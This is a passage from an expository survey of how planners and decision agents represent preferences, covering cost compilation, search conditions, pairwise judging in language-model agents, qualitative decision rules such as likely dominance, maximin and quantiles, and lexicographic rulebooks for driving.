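Suppose the robot has three ordinary actions. Loading its parcels costs 1, delivering to a flat costs 3, and delivering to a farm costs 6. The flat delivery is worth 5 and the farm delivery is worth 4.

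| Plan | Action costs | Value achieved | Utility | Forgo costs | Compiled cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Load, flat | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Load, farm | 7 | 4 | −3 | 5 | 12 |
| Load, flat, farm | 10 | 9 | −1 | 0 | 10 |

In every row, the utility and the compiled cost add up to 9, the total value of the soft goals, so the plan with the lowest compiled cost always has the highest utility. Here that plan is to deliver only to the flat.

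The compilation also worked well in practice. On 180 problems from the 2008 competition, the best cost-minimising planner solved 78 of the compiled problems optimally, while the winner of the soft-goal track had solved 71 of the originals. Among planners that don't guarantee an optimal plan, the cost-based planner LAMA found the best known plan for 97 of 110 problems, against 34 for the best soft-goal planner. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a soft-goal planner had done better than a cost-based one. Keyder and Geffner attributed this mainly to the cost-based planner's poor estimates of remaining cost, which led it to forgo every soft goal.

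Percassi and Gerevini extend the approach to the full set of PDDL3's qualitative preferences. But compilation only re-encodes numbers that the designer has already supplied. Someone who knows only that the flat matters more than the farm cannot set the penalty for either *forgo* action. The robot delivers to the flat if the penalties are 5 and 4, but does nothing if they are 3 and 2, even though the order is the same.

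### What search needs from a cost

A planner can rarely examine every sequence of actions, so shortest-path methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm discard some partial plans. When two partial plans lead to the same state, the algorithm keeps only the better one. This is safe only if adding the same actions to both plans never reverses their ranking. Dijkstra's algorithm also requires that extending a plan never improves it, so that it can stop when the best plan left to extend reaches the goal.

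Sums of non-negative costs meet both conditions, but averages don't. Suppose one route to a junction has a single stretch with a bumpiness of 4, and another has three stretches of 5. The algorithm keeps the first route because its average is lower, and discards the second. If both routes then continue along a stretch of 10, their averages become 7 and 6.25, so the discarded route would have been smoother on average.

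The conditions don't mention addition, and some costs that aren't single numbers also meet them. A planner can judge each route by its worst stretch, using only the labels "smooth", "rough" and "dangerous", ranked from best to worst. It can also use a lexicographic order, comparing routes by number of dangerous crossings and then by distance, without deciding how many kilometres a crossing is worth.

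Some combinations fail, however, because extending two routes in the same way can reverse the planner's preference between them. Suppose a planner compares routes by their worst stretch and breaks ties by distance. It prefers a smooth 10 km route to a rough 2 km route. If both continue along the same 1 km of rough track, their worst stretches tie, and the planner now prefers the shorter route, which is 3 km long rather than 11 km. Comparing distance first and the worst stretch second avoids the problem, because adding the same extension to both routes never changes which is shorter.

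A planner can also use an incomplete order, but it then has to keep every partial plan that no other plan beats, and the number of such plans can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A complete order therefore helps a planner mainly by letting it keep only one plan per state.

Measurement theorists have worked out when costs must behave like ordinary sums. Roughly, the ranking of costs must be complete, and adding the same cost to two others must never change which is better or turn a strict preference into a tie. The sequence in which costs combine must not matter. Any advantage, however small, must outweigh any other if repeated often enough. Judging routes by their worst stretch violates the requirement about ties, because adding the same bad stretch to two routes can make them equal. Strict priorities violate the requirement about repetition, because no number of lower-priority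 gains outweighs a higher-priority one. A designer who accepts all these requirements can use numbers without making any further judgement, but search alone doesn't require them all.

The practical case for sums is stronger. Heuristic methods such as A* speed up the search by adding an estimate of the remaining cost to the cost so far, and planners can generate this estimate automatically by solving a simplified problem. Most of this software assumes that each action has a cost. Keyder and Geffner mention an earlier, fully numeric method that recorded soft goals in numeric variables and valued them at the end of the plan, but the heuristics of the time could not handle a metric that depended on the final state.

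### Planners and solvers that keep an order

Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011) present LPP, the preference language that Visser and colleagues adapted. A user ranks conditions on the whole course of a plan and gives each a value. The values only have to come from an ordered scale, which could run from "excellent" to "unacceptable". A combination of preferences can take the value of its worst part, and a choice between preferences can take the value of its best part, because both operations need only the order. Visser and colleagues summed values across statements, which requires more than an order.

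LPP still assumes commensurability, meaning that preferences can be ranked on a common scale. A user who calls a direct flight "good" and a central hotel "excellent" has compared the two, even if only by rank. Separate rankings of flights and hotels would not provide that comparison. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, LPP works with any planner that accepts preferences written in linear temporal logic, which expresses conditions such as "always" and "eventually". *A General Framework for Expressing Preferences* starts instead from a relation between whole histories of states and actions. It can treat low total cost as one preference among others, and it can also encode PDDL3.

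Answer set programming offers both numeric weights and qualitative priorities. The programmer writes logical rules, and a solver finds sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy them. Each answer set could describe one complete plan. A weak constraint is a rule that an answer set may break, and it carries a weight and a priority level. The solver adds up the weights of the broken constraints at each level, then compares the totals from the highest level down.

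A designer with several preferences and no weights can put each preference on its own level, which makes the priorities strict, or put them all on one level with a weight of 1, which makes every violation equally bad. Either way, the solver ranks all the answer sets, so weak constraints can't leave two of them incomparable.

In a system called asprin, the programmer defines what makes one answer set better than another, using any strict preference relation that a logic program can test. For the robot, one plan could be better than another if it breaks only some of the preferences that the other breaks, and no new ones. The system finds an answer set, uses the solver to look for a better one, and repeats this until none exists. A plan that leaves the parcels wet and a plan that leaves the robot away from the depot can then both be optimal. Each improvement takes another call to the solver,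 and the designer still needs some way to choose among the optimal plans.

### Scores and comparisons in language-model agents

Designers of agents built on language models face a similar choice at run time. When a model attempts the same task several times, the results differ, and one of them is often right. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) pooled attempts from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks. But the agent has to identify the successful attempt. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming et al., 2026) found that agents consistently produced a correct solution more often than they chose it.

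The simplest method scores each attempt and picks the one with the highest score. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica (2026)*, an agent rehearses a task in a simulation, scores the predicted outcomes and carries out only the best attempt. With GPT-5.4, the success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, rose from 52.3% with one rehearsal to 65.3% with 16. Similar scores can also guide a search, as in a procedure described in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation (2026)*, which scores partial solutions as the model writes them and continues only with the top fraction.

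Separate scores often fail to distinguish the candidates, though. In one programming problem reported by Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, the model gave 12 of its 16 solutions the maximum score of 10 and then selected one that was too slow. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found ties in 67% of the pairs scored this way. Both works also tested judges that see two candidates side by side:

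| Test | Separate scores | Side-by-side judging |
|---|---|---|
| Software issues resolved, SWE-bench Lite (Singh and colleagues) | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| Programming problems solved, CodeContests, with GPT-OSS-20B (Singh and colleagues) | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Share of the possible gain over random choice, two chatbot answers (Landesberg) | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Comparing candidates can take more computation than scoring them separately, because 16 candidates form 120 pairs. Singh and colleagues limit the computation by concentrating on candidates with similar records so far, and usually make two or three comparisons per candidate. Comparisons also did better when both methods used the same total number of model calls. With 64 calls, a small model solved about 45% of coding problems using comparisons and 33% using separate scores.

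These results don't show that agents can do without numbers. Singh and colleagues' judge rates both candidates from 1 to 10, and the program weights each win by the difference between the ratings. Suppose a candidate beats one rival by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 5. The win weighs 6/9 and the loss 1/9, so the candidate's weighted win rate is 6/7. If it had won the first comparison by 4 to 3, its rate would be 1/2, even though the judge would have preferred the same candidate in each pair. *Choosing Before Acting (2026)* also turns comparisons into numbers. A model simulates how a task would continue after each of two tool choices and judges whether each continuation would succeed. The program uses these verdicts to estimate the value of each choice.

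Kwok and colleagues instead make the scores finer. A standard judge outputs one rating, while their method averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The standard ratings tied in 26.7% of comparisons and the averaged scores never did. In one example, a model made 100 comparisons of a correct and an incorrect attempt to speed up a database query. The standard ratings were higher for the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The averaged scores were higher for the correct attempt 77 times and for the incorrect attempt 23 times. Breaking the standard judge's ties with coin tosses would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times in total, so the finer scores did carry extra information.

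The candidates' scores may still be very close. *Agent-as-a-Verifier (2026)* reports the same kind of score, from a different model, for 180 attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, and 139 of the scores were between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kwok and colleagues' judge also sees two attempts at once, so the evidence supports side-by-side judging more clearly than it supports giving up scores.

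Some agents select without scores. The selector in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents (2026)* reads a list of possible next actions and returns the position of the best one. For agents that operate a computer, *Scaling Agents for Computer Use (2025)* turns each attempt into a short narrative, and a judge compares the narratives. But choosing from a larger group can be harder than judging a pair. In *Time to REFLECT (2026)*, judges were less accurate when finding one verified answer among four to seven flawed alternatives than when scoring it against one alternative at a time.

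In the coding benchmarks, tests determine whether a solution works, so a score is mostly an estimate of whether it will pass. The score becomes a judgement of value when several solutions work and users want different things from them. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, run a knockout tournament in which separate judges compare two candidates on different aspects and then vote. This beat both yes-or-no approval on the same aspects and a general pairwise judge with the same budget. Users can choose the aspects in plain language, but the vote still trades them off. If the aspects are speed, memory use and readability, with one vote each, a program that wins narrowly on speed and memory use will beat one that is far more readable.

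## Choosing under uncertainty from orderings alone

A planner that knows where each route leads can choose by ranking the results. A delivery robot more often knows only what might happen, so it also has to weigh likely gains against less likely losses. Suppose a parcel can arrive early, on time or late, or get lost, and the customer ranks the four outcomes in that order. The robot has three routes:

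| Route | Early | On time | Late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| High street | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Park | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The customer's ranking doesn't settle the choice. The canal usually gives the best outcome, the park never gives the worst, and the high street is a compromise. Decision theorists normally resolve such choices by asking about gambles and using the answers to turn the ranking into interval utilities.

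### How gambles produce utilities

As before, the customer matches each middle outcome with a gamble between the best outcome, early delivery (utility 1), and the worst, loss (utility 0). If an on-time delivery is as good as a 90% chance of early delivery and a 10% chance of loss, it gets 0.9. If a late delivery is as good as a 50% chance of each, it gets 0.5.

The robot can now reduce every route to a gamble between early delivery and loss. On the high street, 90% of deliveries are on time, and each of those is as good as a 90% chance of an early one, so the route is as good as a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of early delivery. The park is as good as a 50% chance, and the canal already offers a 60% chance. The customer should prefer the high street because it is equivalent to the highest chance of early delivery. The three percentages are also the routes' expected utilities.

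Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works whenever someone's ranking of gambles is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions:

- Continuity: for any outcome between the best and the worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. A customer who would accept no risk of loss, however small, for an earlier delivery violates this condition.
- Independence: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it stays so when the same chance of the same third gamble is added to both.

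Independence is the most important assumption here because it allowed the robot to replace "on time" with an equally good gamble inside the high street's prospects. Without it, we could usually still assign numbers to the gambles, but a gamble's number would not have to be the average of its outcomes' numbers.

The customer's ranking of four outcomes did not contain the judgements about gambles that the 0.9 and the 0.5 summarise. Collecting such judgements can take a long time. Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, points out that a full calibration needs at least as many questions as there are possible worlds. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 worlds. The user must either answer every question in advance or be available whenever the agent needs to ask, and people have no ready answer to many of the questions.

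Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does without given probabilities as well. Savage's agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows evidently thinks rain more likely, and one of Savage's axioms requires this preference to be the same for every prize. Another axiom, the sure-thing principle, serves the same purpose as the independence axiom. If two acts have the same result when it snows, their ranking must not depend on what that result is. With some further conditions, one of which requires infinitely many states, the ranking of acts fixes both a probability for each event and an interval utility for each outcome, and the agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility.

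Savage therefore derived all the numbers from an ordering, but that ordering is very large. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000) remark in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* that most of the acts in it are fictitious. The customer would have to rank an act that delivers the parcel early if it rains and loses it in any other weather, even if no route works like that. A designer usually has much less information, perhaps a ranking of outcomes from the customer and a separate ranking of events by likelihood from a weather service.

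### Likely dominance

Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, asked how to compare acts using only those two rankings. The natural method is now called likely dominance. Take the states in which act f does at least as well as act g, and the states in which g does at least as well as f. Then f is at least as good as g if the former set is at least as likely as the latter:

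f ≿ g if and only if [f ≿ g] is at least as likely as [g ≿ f]

where the square brackets stand for the set of states in which the comparison holds. The rule needs no numbers, and it never has to compare a likelihood with a desirability. For the parcel it picks the canal, because the canal beats each of the other routes whenever it delivers, which is 60% of the time. The rule takes no account of how bad the other 40% is.

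Unfortunately, it can also produce circular preferences. Dubois and colleagues give this example with six states:

| State | Probability | Act f | Act g | Act h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2/9 | 5 | 0 | −25 |
| s2 | 1/9 | 100 | −15 | 0 |
| s3 | 1/9 | 0 | 100 | −40 |
| s4 | 2/9 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| s5 | 1/9 | −10 | 0 | 40 |
| s6 | 2/9 | −10 | 10 | 0 |

- f does better than g in s1, s2 and s4, which have a total probability of 5/9.
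- g does better than h in s1, s3 and s6, also 5/9.
- h does better than f in s4, s5 and s6, again 5/9.

So f beats g, g beats h, and h beats f. Any other figures with the same order within each row would give the same cycle. If the figures were interval utilities, h would have by far the lowest expected utility, about −1.1 against 8.9 for f, yet it beats f.

The states behave like blocs of voters, each with votes in proportion to its probability, and the circle is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, give a simpler version with three equally likely states and three outcomes (best, middle and worst). Each act assigns the outcomes to the states in a different rotation. Every act therefore gives each outcome a one-third chance, but likely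 dominance still puts the acts in a circle, each beating the next by two states to one.

### Why the most plausible states take over

Fargier and Perny prove that likely dominance, with some likelihood relation between events, is the only rule that satisfies their axioms for choosing without numbers. Their main axiom, which later work calls ordinal invariance, requires the preference between two acts to depend only on which act does better in each state, not on how much better it does or on any third act. They also assume that the agent can compare any two outcomes obtained for certain, and that the ranking of outcomes is the same in every state. The result doesn't assume that the agent's preferences between acts are complete or transitive.

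Requiring transitive preferences restricts the likelihood relation severely. Suppose dry weather has a 40% chance, and rain and snow have 30% each. Three plans do as follows:

| Plan | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | fair | fair |
| B | fair | good | fair |
| C | bad | good | good |

Plan A beats plan B because A is better in dry weather, B is better in rain, and dry weather is more likely than rain. Plan B beats plan C because B is better in dry weather, C is better in snow, and dry weather is more likely than snow. By transitivity, A must beat C. But C is better than A in both rain and snow, so A can beat C only if dry weather is more likely than rain and snow together, which is false if the chance of dry weather is 40%.

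The same reasoning applies to any three events that cannot occur together, so an event that is more likely than each of the other two must also be more likely than the two combined. Most probability distributions don't satisfy this requirement, except in special cases such as 60%, 30% and 10%, where each state is more likely than all the less likely ones put together.

Fargier and Perny describe what is left when an agent has at least three levels of outcome and its strict preferences are transitive. There is exactly one core group of states. An act that does better in every core state is preferred, regardless of what happens in the others. If one act does better in some core state and its rival does better in another, neither is strictly preferred. An agent that considers every state equally plausible has all the states in its core, so it can prefer an act only if no state favours the alternative.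 At the other extreme the core is a single state, which decides every comparison in which the two acts differ there. (Arrow's theorem about voting has the same structure, with voters in place of states.)

If indifference must be transitive too, and the agent must rank or tie every two acts, it must also rank all possible states by plausibility, with no ties. The agent compares acts in the most plausible state and moves to the next state only if the acts tie. A later paper, *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Perny, 2003), connects these likelihood relations to non-monotonic reasoning. Programs that reason this way draw default conclusions, such as that a bird can fly, by considering only the most normal situations that fit what they know.

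Possibility theory supplies likelihood relations that avoid cycles of strict preference. It ranks states by plausibility and treats an event as exactly as plausible as its most plausible state, so adding less plausible states to an event doesn't change its plausibility. Even then, indifference isn't transitive. Suppose dry weather and rain are equally plausible and snow is less so. One plan works only in dry weather, another works in dry weather or snow, and a third works only in rain. The rain plan ties with both of the others, but the plan that also works in snow is better than the one that works only in dry weather. Under the rule, these are ties, but improving the dry-weather plan so that it also works in snow doesn't break its tie with the rain plan, so they behave more like preference gaps.

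### The cook who never uses a cup

Dubois and colleagues test the rule on a famous example of Savage's. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with the sixth, which may be rotten. The numbers are rank labels for the six possible outcomes, with 6 the best:

| Act | Egg is fresh | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (6) | nothing to eat (1) |
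| Break it into a cup first | six-egg omelette, a cup to wash (5) | five-egg omelette, a cup to wash (3) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted (2) | five-egg omelette (4) |

If the cook thinks the egg is more likely to be fresh, likely dominance recommends breaking it straight into the bowl, since that is the best act in the fresh state. If the cook thinks it is more likely to be rotten, the rule recommends throwing it away. If the two are equally likely, all three acts tie. The rule never prefers the cup to both other acts, because the cup is a hedge, second best in either state, and the rule ignores how bad the loss would be in the less likely state. Dubois and colleagues expect a cook who follows this rule to go hungry often and throw away many fresh eggs.

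An agent that followed the likely-dominance rule would also never buy insurance against an unlikely accident, because the premium is wasted in the more likely state. Dubois and colleagues conclude that a theory built on this rule leads either to very risky decisions or to almost no decisions at all. They blame the rule and find no fault with most of Savage's other axioms. They leave open whether another rule could be both cautious and decisive without numbers or a common scale for likelihood and desirability. Designers who want an alternative have to give up one of the assumptions that led to likely dominance.

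### Maximin

One option is to ignore how likely each state is. Maximin picks the act whose worst possible outcome is best, so it needs only a ranking of outcomes and a list of the states the agent can't rule out. In the egg example, the worst outcomes are 1 for the bowl, 3 for the cup and 2 for the bin, so maximin picks the cup.

Brafman and Tennenholtz worked out which patterns of behaviour maximin can produce. Their agent has a policy that assigns an action to every set of states it might consider possible. The earlier *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) illustrates this with a policy for wearing a sweater:

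| Weather the agent considers possible | Wear a sweater? |
|---|---|
| Cold | yes |
| Mild | no |
| Hot | no |
| Cold or mild | yes |
| Cold or hot | no |
| Mild or hot | no |
| Cold, mild or hot | no |

With two actions, a policy fits maximin exactly when it is closed under unions. This means that if the agent chooses the same action for two sets of states, it also chooses that action when it knows only that the true state is in one set or the other. Here the answer is "no" for mild weather and "no" for cold or hot weather, so it must also be "no" when all three are possible.

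The proof also constructs the values. It gives 0 to wearing a sweater in hot weather, 1 to going without one in the cold, 2 to wearing one in mild weather, and 3 to the right choice in each kind of weather. If cold and mild weather are possible, the worst case is 2 with the sweater and 1 without, so the agent wears it. Only the order of these values matters, so any others in the same order would reproduce the policy. The values also take up much less space than the policy, which needs an entry for every set of states, or more than a million entries for 20 states.

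For three or more actions, Brafman and Tennenholtz add a condition that makes the agent's dislikes transitive. If the agent dislikes jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain, and skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow, then it must dislike jogging in warm weather more than walking in the snow. This condition also makes the agent base its choices on dislikes alone. A version that compared likes instead would produce maximax, which picks the action with the best possible outcome.

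Closure under unions sounds just as reasonable, but it can require an agent to ignore how likely the outcomes are. Suppose Alex likes only Swiss chocolate, and would eat an unmarked bar that is either Swiss or American, and also one that is either Swiss or French. If his policy is closed under unions, he must also eat a bar that could be Swiss, French or American. If he would eat a bar that is either Swiss or from any one other country, he must also eat one that could be Swiss, German, French, American, Canadian or Israeli. Each added country seems to make a Swiss bar less likely, but a maximin agent cannot take that into account. For the same reason, a robot that uses maximin will avoid a route with a one-in-a-million chance of losing the parcel as firmly as it avoids the canal.

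A designer could limit the damage by applying maximin only to the most plausible states. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that this restriction adds no new policies if the values can depend on both the action and the state. Raising all the values in the less plausible states enough has the same effect, because the worst case then never occurs in those states. The restriction does add policies if the values depend only on outcomes, as in the customer's ranking of deliveries, because a lost parcel must then be equally bad in every state.

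Brafman and Tennenholtz also reply to the textbook examples in which maximin gives up a large, likely gain to avoid a tiny loss. These examples assume that the payoff figures measure value independently of how the agent chooses. If an observer inferred the figures from a maximin agent's own choices, the agent's choice is not odd. This is a fair defence of maximin as a description of behaviour, but it is less help to a designer whose customer has ranked the outcomes beforehand and would gladly accept a one-in-a-million risk of loss for an early delivery.

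Maximin violates the sure-thing principle as well. Suppose plan A gives a level-2 outcome in rain, plan B gives a level-1 outcome in rain, and both give level 3 in dry weather. Maximin prefers A because its worst case is better. Now lower the dry-weather outcome to level 1 for both plans. Their worst cases are now equal, so maximin is indifferent, even though A still does better in rain and the plans do equally well in dry weather.

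### Possibilistic criteria

Another option is to keep likelihood but put it on the same ordered scale as desirability. Possibility theory has a pessimistic criterion of this kind, which is a graded version of maximin. Let π(s) be the plausibility of state s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully plausible, and let u be the level of an outcome on the same scale. The value of an act f is:

v(f) = min over all states s of max(1 − π(s), u(f(s)))

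The 1 − π(s) term is the state's implausibility. A bad outcome counts in full when its state is fully plausible, but in an implausible state it can't lower the act's value below that state's implausibility. If every state is fully plausible, the formula reduces to maximin. The optimistic counterpart swaps the minimum and maximum and uses π(s) instead of 1 − π(s), so a good outcome can't raise the act's value above its state's plausibility.

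The formula contains no sums or products, and this can make it look purely ordinal. Fargier and Perny show that it isn't with an example that has two states, one fully plausible and the other with plausibility 0.5. Act f gives the best of four outcomes in the fully plausible state and the worst in the other. Act g gives the second-best outcome and the third-best. Two numberings of the outcomes, both in the right order, lead to opposite choices:

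| Numbers for the four outcomes, best to worst | Value of f | Value of g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

In the top row every outcome is below 0.5, so the less plausible state drops out and f wins because it does better in the more plausible state. In the bottom row every outcome is above 0.5, so the less plausible state counts and f loses because of its bad result there. The rankings of outcomes and of states are the same in both rows, and only how the outcomes compare with the plausibilities differs. That comparison is the judgement of commensurability that likely dominance avoids, and a designer has to get it from the user or make it up.

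The criterion does give sensible advice about the egg. Suppose the cook considers a fresh egg fully plausible and places the implausibility of a rotten one on the scale of the six outcomes, from 0 (fully plausible) to 6 (impossible):

| Implausibility of a rotten egg | Bowl | Cup | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The cook breaks the egg into the cup when seriously doubting that it is fresh, as Dubois and colleagues think a sensible cook should, and into the bowl after ruling out that it is rotten. But the bowl and the cup tie at levels 3, 4 and 5, so the criterion gives no advice over half of the range in which there is some doubt but not much. The criterion can assign only as many values as the scale has levels, so many different acts get the same value.

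Some of these ties are hard to defend. Each act's value comes from a single state, so differences in the other states are ignored. A robot comparing two routes that both risk a crash in plausible weather may be indifferent between them even if one is faster in every other kind of weather. *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty* (Dubois and Fargier, 2003) lists this lack of discrimination as a typical fault of qualitative rules, along with indecision and an excessive focus on the most plausible states.

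### Repairing the ties brings back expected utility

Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, asked whether a qualitative criterion could avoid the unreasonable ties. They required it to rank one act strictly above another whenever the first does at least as well in every state and better in some possible state. The criteria they found that meet this requirement are all special kinds of expected utility.

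Leximin, a rule that Fargier and Sabbadin's criteria generalise, shows how this can happen. It compares the worst outcomes of two acts, as maximin does, but if they tie it goes on to the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. Suppose there are three equally likely states and four levels of outcome, with these utilities:

| Outcome | Excellent | Good | Fair | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
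| Utility | 0 | −1 | −4 | −16 |

One fair outcome lowers the total more than three good ones, and one bad outcome lowers it more than three fair ones. Adding up the utilities therefore always gives the leximin ranking. An act with one bad, one excellent and one good outcome totals −17. An act with one bad and two good outcomes totals −18, so the sum ranks it lower, whereas maximin would tie the two. An act with three fair outcomes totals −12 and ranks above both. Dividing the totals by three gives the expected utilities and keeps the same order.

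Getting these numbers requires no questions about gambles, and any others with sufficiently large steps would give the same choices. In that sense the criterion stays qualitative, as Fargier and Sabbadin emphasise, and a program can apply it by sorting and comparing outcomes without arithmetic. But the large steps make the agent extremely cautious. It will accept three fair outcomes rather than take a one-in-three risk of a bad one, even if the other two outcomes are excellent. A user who would accept that risk needs smaller steps, and the order of the outcomes doesn't determine how small they should be.

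### Targets and stochastic dominance

Fargier and Perny suggest giving up the part of ordinal invariance that forbids comparisons with a third act. The agent could have a target and prefer the act that is more likely to meet it. This needs only a ranking of events by likelihood, and it can't produce a circle if that ranking is transitive. For the parcel, the choice depends entirely on the target:

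| Target | Canal | High street | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| On time or better | 60% | 90% | 0% |
| Late or better | 60% | 90% | 100% |

The rule suits a customer who needs the parcel for a birthday well, because that customer has a target. Most customers care about more than one threshold, and the rule accounts for only one. If the target is "on time or better", the rule treats a parcel that arrives a day late the same as one that is lost.

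If no single target is right, the agent can require one act to do at least as well as another on every target. This is stochastic dominance, which economists and statisticians use with ordinary probabilities. If one gamble dominates another, every expected-utility maximiser who agrees on the order of the outcomes will find it at least as good, however they space the utilities, so a designer who relies on dominance doesn't have to choose a spacing. Fargier and Perny propose versions that use only a likelihood relation, and note that these are transitive but may be incomplete.

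That incompleteness matters in practice. In the parcel example, no route is at least as good as another in every row of the table, so stochastic dominance ranks none of the three pairs. It doesn't rank any of the three acts in the six-state example either. It is most useful for discarding options that are worse on every target. For instance, the robot could drop a towpath route with a 50% chance of early delivery and a 50% chance of loss, because the canal dominates it.

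### Medians and other quantiles

Stochastic dominance uses the probabilities of outcomes but only the order of their utilities. Comparing gambles by their medians uses the same information and gives a complete ranking. A gamble's median is the outcome at which the cumulative probability, added up from worst to best, first reaches one half. A gamble that stochastically dominates another never has a worse median.

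The three criteria make three different choices for the parcel:

| Criterion | Canal | High street | Park | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.5 | High street |
| Maximin | lost | lost | late | Park |
| Median | early | on time | late | Canal |

Only the expected-utility row depends on the spacing of the utilities. If on-time and late deliveries had utilities of 0.97 and 0.95, the park would have the highest expected utility at 0.95, ahead of the high street at about 0.87. If they had utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the canal would have the highest at 0.6, ahead of the high street at 0.54. The customer ranks the outcomes the same way in all three cases, but expected utility can select any of the routes, while maximin always selects the park and the median always selects the canal.

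An agent can also maximise a quantile other than the median, such as the outcome a tenth or a third of the way up from the worst. Marzena Rostek gave axioms in Savage's framework for an agent that maximises a fixed quantile. Christopher Chambers showed that quantiles are essentially the only summaries of a gamble that respect stochastic dominance and are unaffected by relabelling the outcomes in the same order. The pessimistic possibilistic criterion is related to quantiles. It belongs to a family called Sugeno integrals, which *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, 1998) describes as medians that take the place of the average in expected utility.

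Choosing the quantile is a judgement about risk. For the parcel, any quantile below 10% selects the park, any between 10% and 40% selects the high street, and any above 40% selects the canal. The designer has replaced a utility for each outcome with a single number that applies to all of them. This number is far easier for a customer to provide, but it can't express that a lost parcel is a disaster and a late one a mild nuisance. If the canal route had a 40% chance of causing a fire at the depot instead of a 40% chance of losing the parcel, a robot using the median would still choose it.

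Quantile maximisers also give up independence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a thief takes the parcel before the robot sets off. The canal's chance of early delivery falls to 48%, so its median outcome is now a lost parcel. The high street still has a 72% chance of an on-time delivery, so the median robot switches from the canal to the high street, even though the thief affects all the routes equally. Under expected utility, every route's value falls by a fifth, so the high street still ranks first. If the thief doesn't appear, the original probabilities apply again as the median robot leaves the depot, and it goes back to preferring the canal.

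## Strict priorities between rules, and the weights that stand in for them

An interval utility can't represent the preferences of a customer who would accept no risk of losing a parcel, however small, for an earlier delivery. Designers of self-driving cars often want this kind of preference. They rank avoiding collisions above keeping to the lane, and keeping to the lane above a smooth ride, so that no amount of smoothness can make up for a collision. A lexicographic order expresses this directly because it uses lower-ranked rules only to break ties.

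In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) describe weighting as the most common way to set priorities in motion planning. They add that suitable weights vary greatly between traffic situations and are easy to misread. Weights persist mainly because most optimisers need a single number to minimise.

### Rulebooks

In 2019, Censi and colleagues introduced a format for such priorities called a rulebook. A rule is a function that takes a finished drive, including what the other road users did, and returns a number that is zero if the car complied and grows with the severity of the violation. Each rule can have its own unit. A collision rule might use the energy of the impact, and a lane rule might use how far the car strayed.

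The designer then orders the rules by importance. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives an example of each possible relation between two rules. Avoiding collisions has strict priority over using turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable surface and following the lane direction have equal rank. Protecting property and protecting animals are incomparable.

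One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less. This always produces a preference order, but the order may be incomplete. Suppose collision avoidance ranks above both traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. Any drive without a crash, however rough, then beats any drive with one. If neither drive crashes, and one is smoother while the other holds up less traffic, the order does not rank them. Giving traffic flow and comfort equal rank would not change this, because neither would have higher priority. Wongpiromsarn associates equal rank with weighted sums, but the designer still has to supply the weights.

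If one rule in every pair has strict priority, the rulebook is a lexicographic order and can compare any two plans. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, notes that a designer can always complete an incomplete rulebook this way without contradicting any of its preferences. The best plan under the completed rulebook is also unbeaten under the original, but completing it differently might have led to a different plan.

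### Debreu's counterexample

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities. Suppose the first rule concerns impact speed and the second discomfort, each of which can take any value in some range, and a utility function fits the order. At any impact speed, a smooth drive must have a higher utility than a rough one, so their utilities bound an interval. The intervals for different impact speeds cannot overlap, because even the roughest drive at the lower speed beats the smoothest drive at the higher speed.

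Every interval contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so every impact speed would need its own fraction. A list can include every fraction, but no list can include every real number in a range, so there are too few fractions and the utility function cannot exist.

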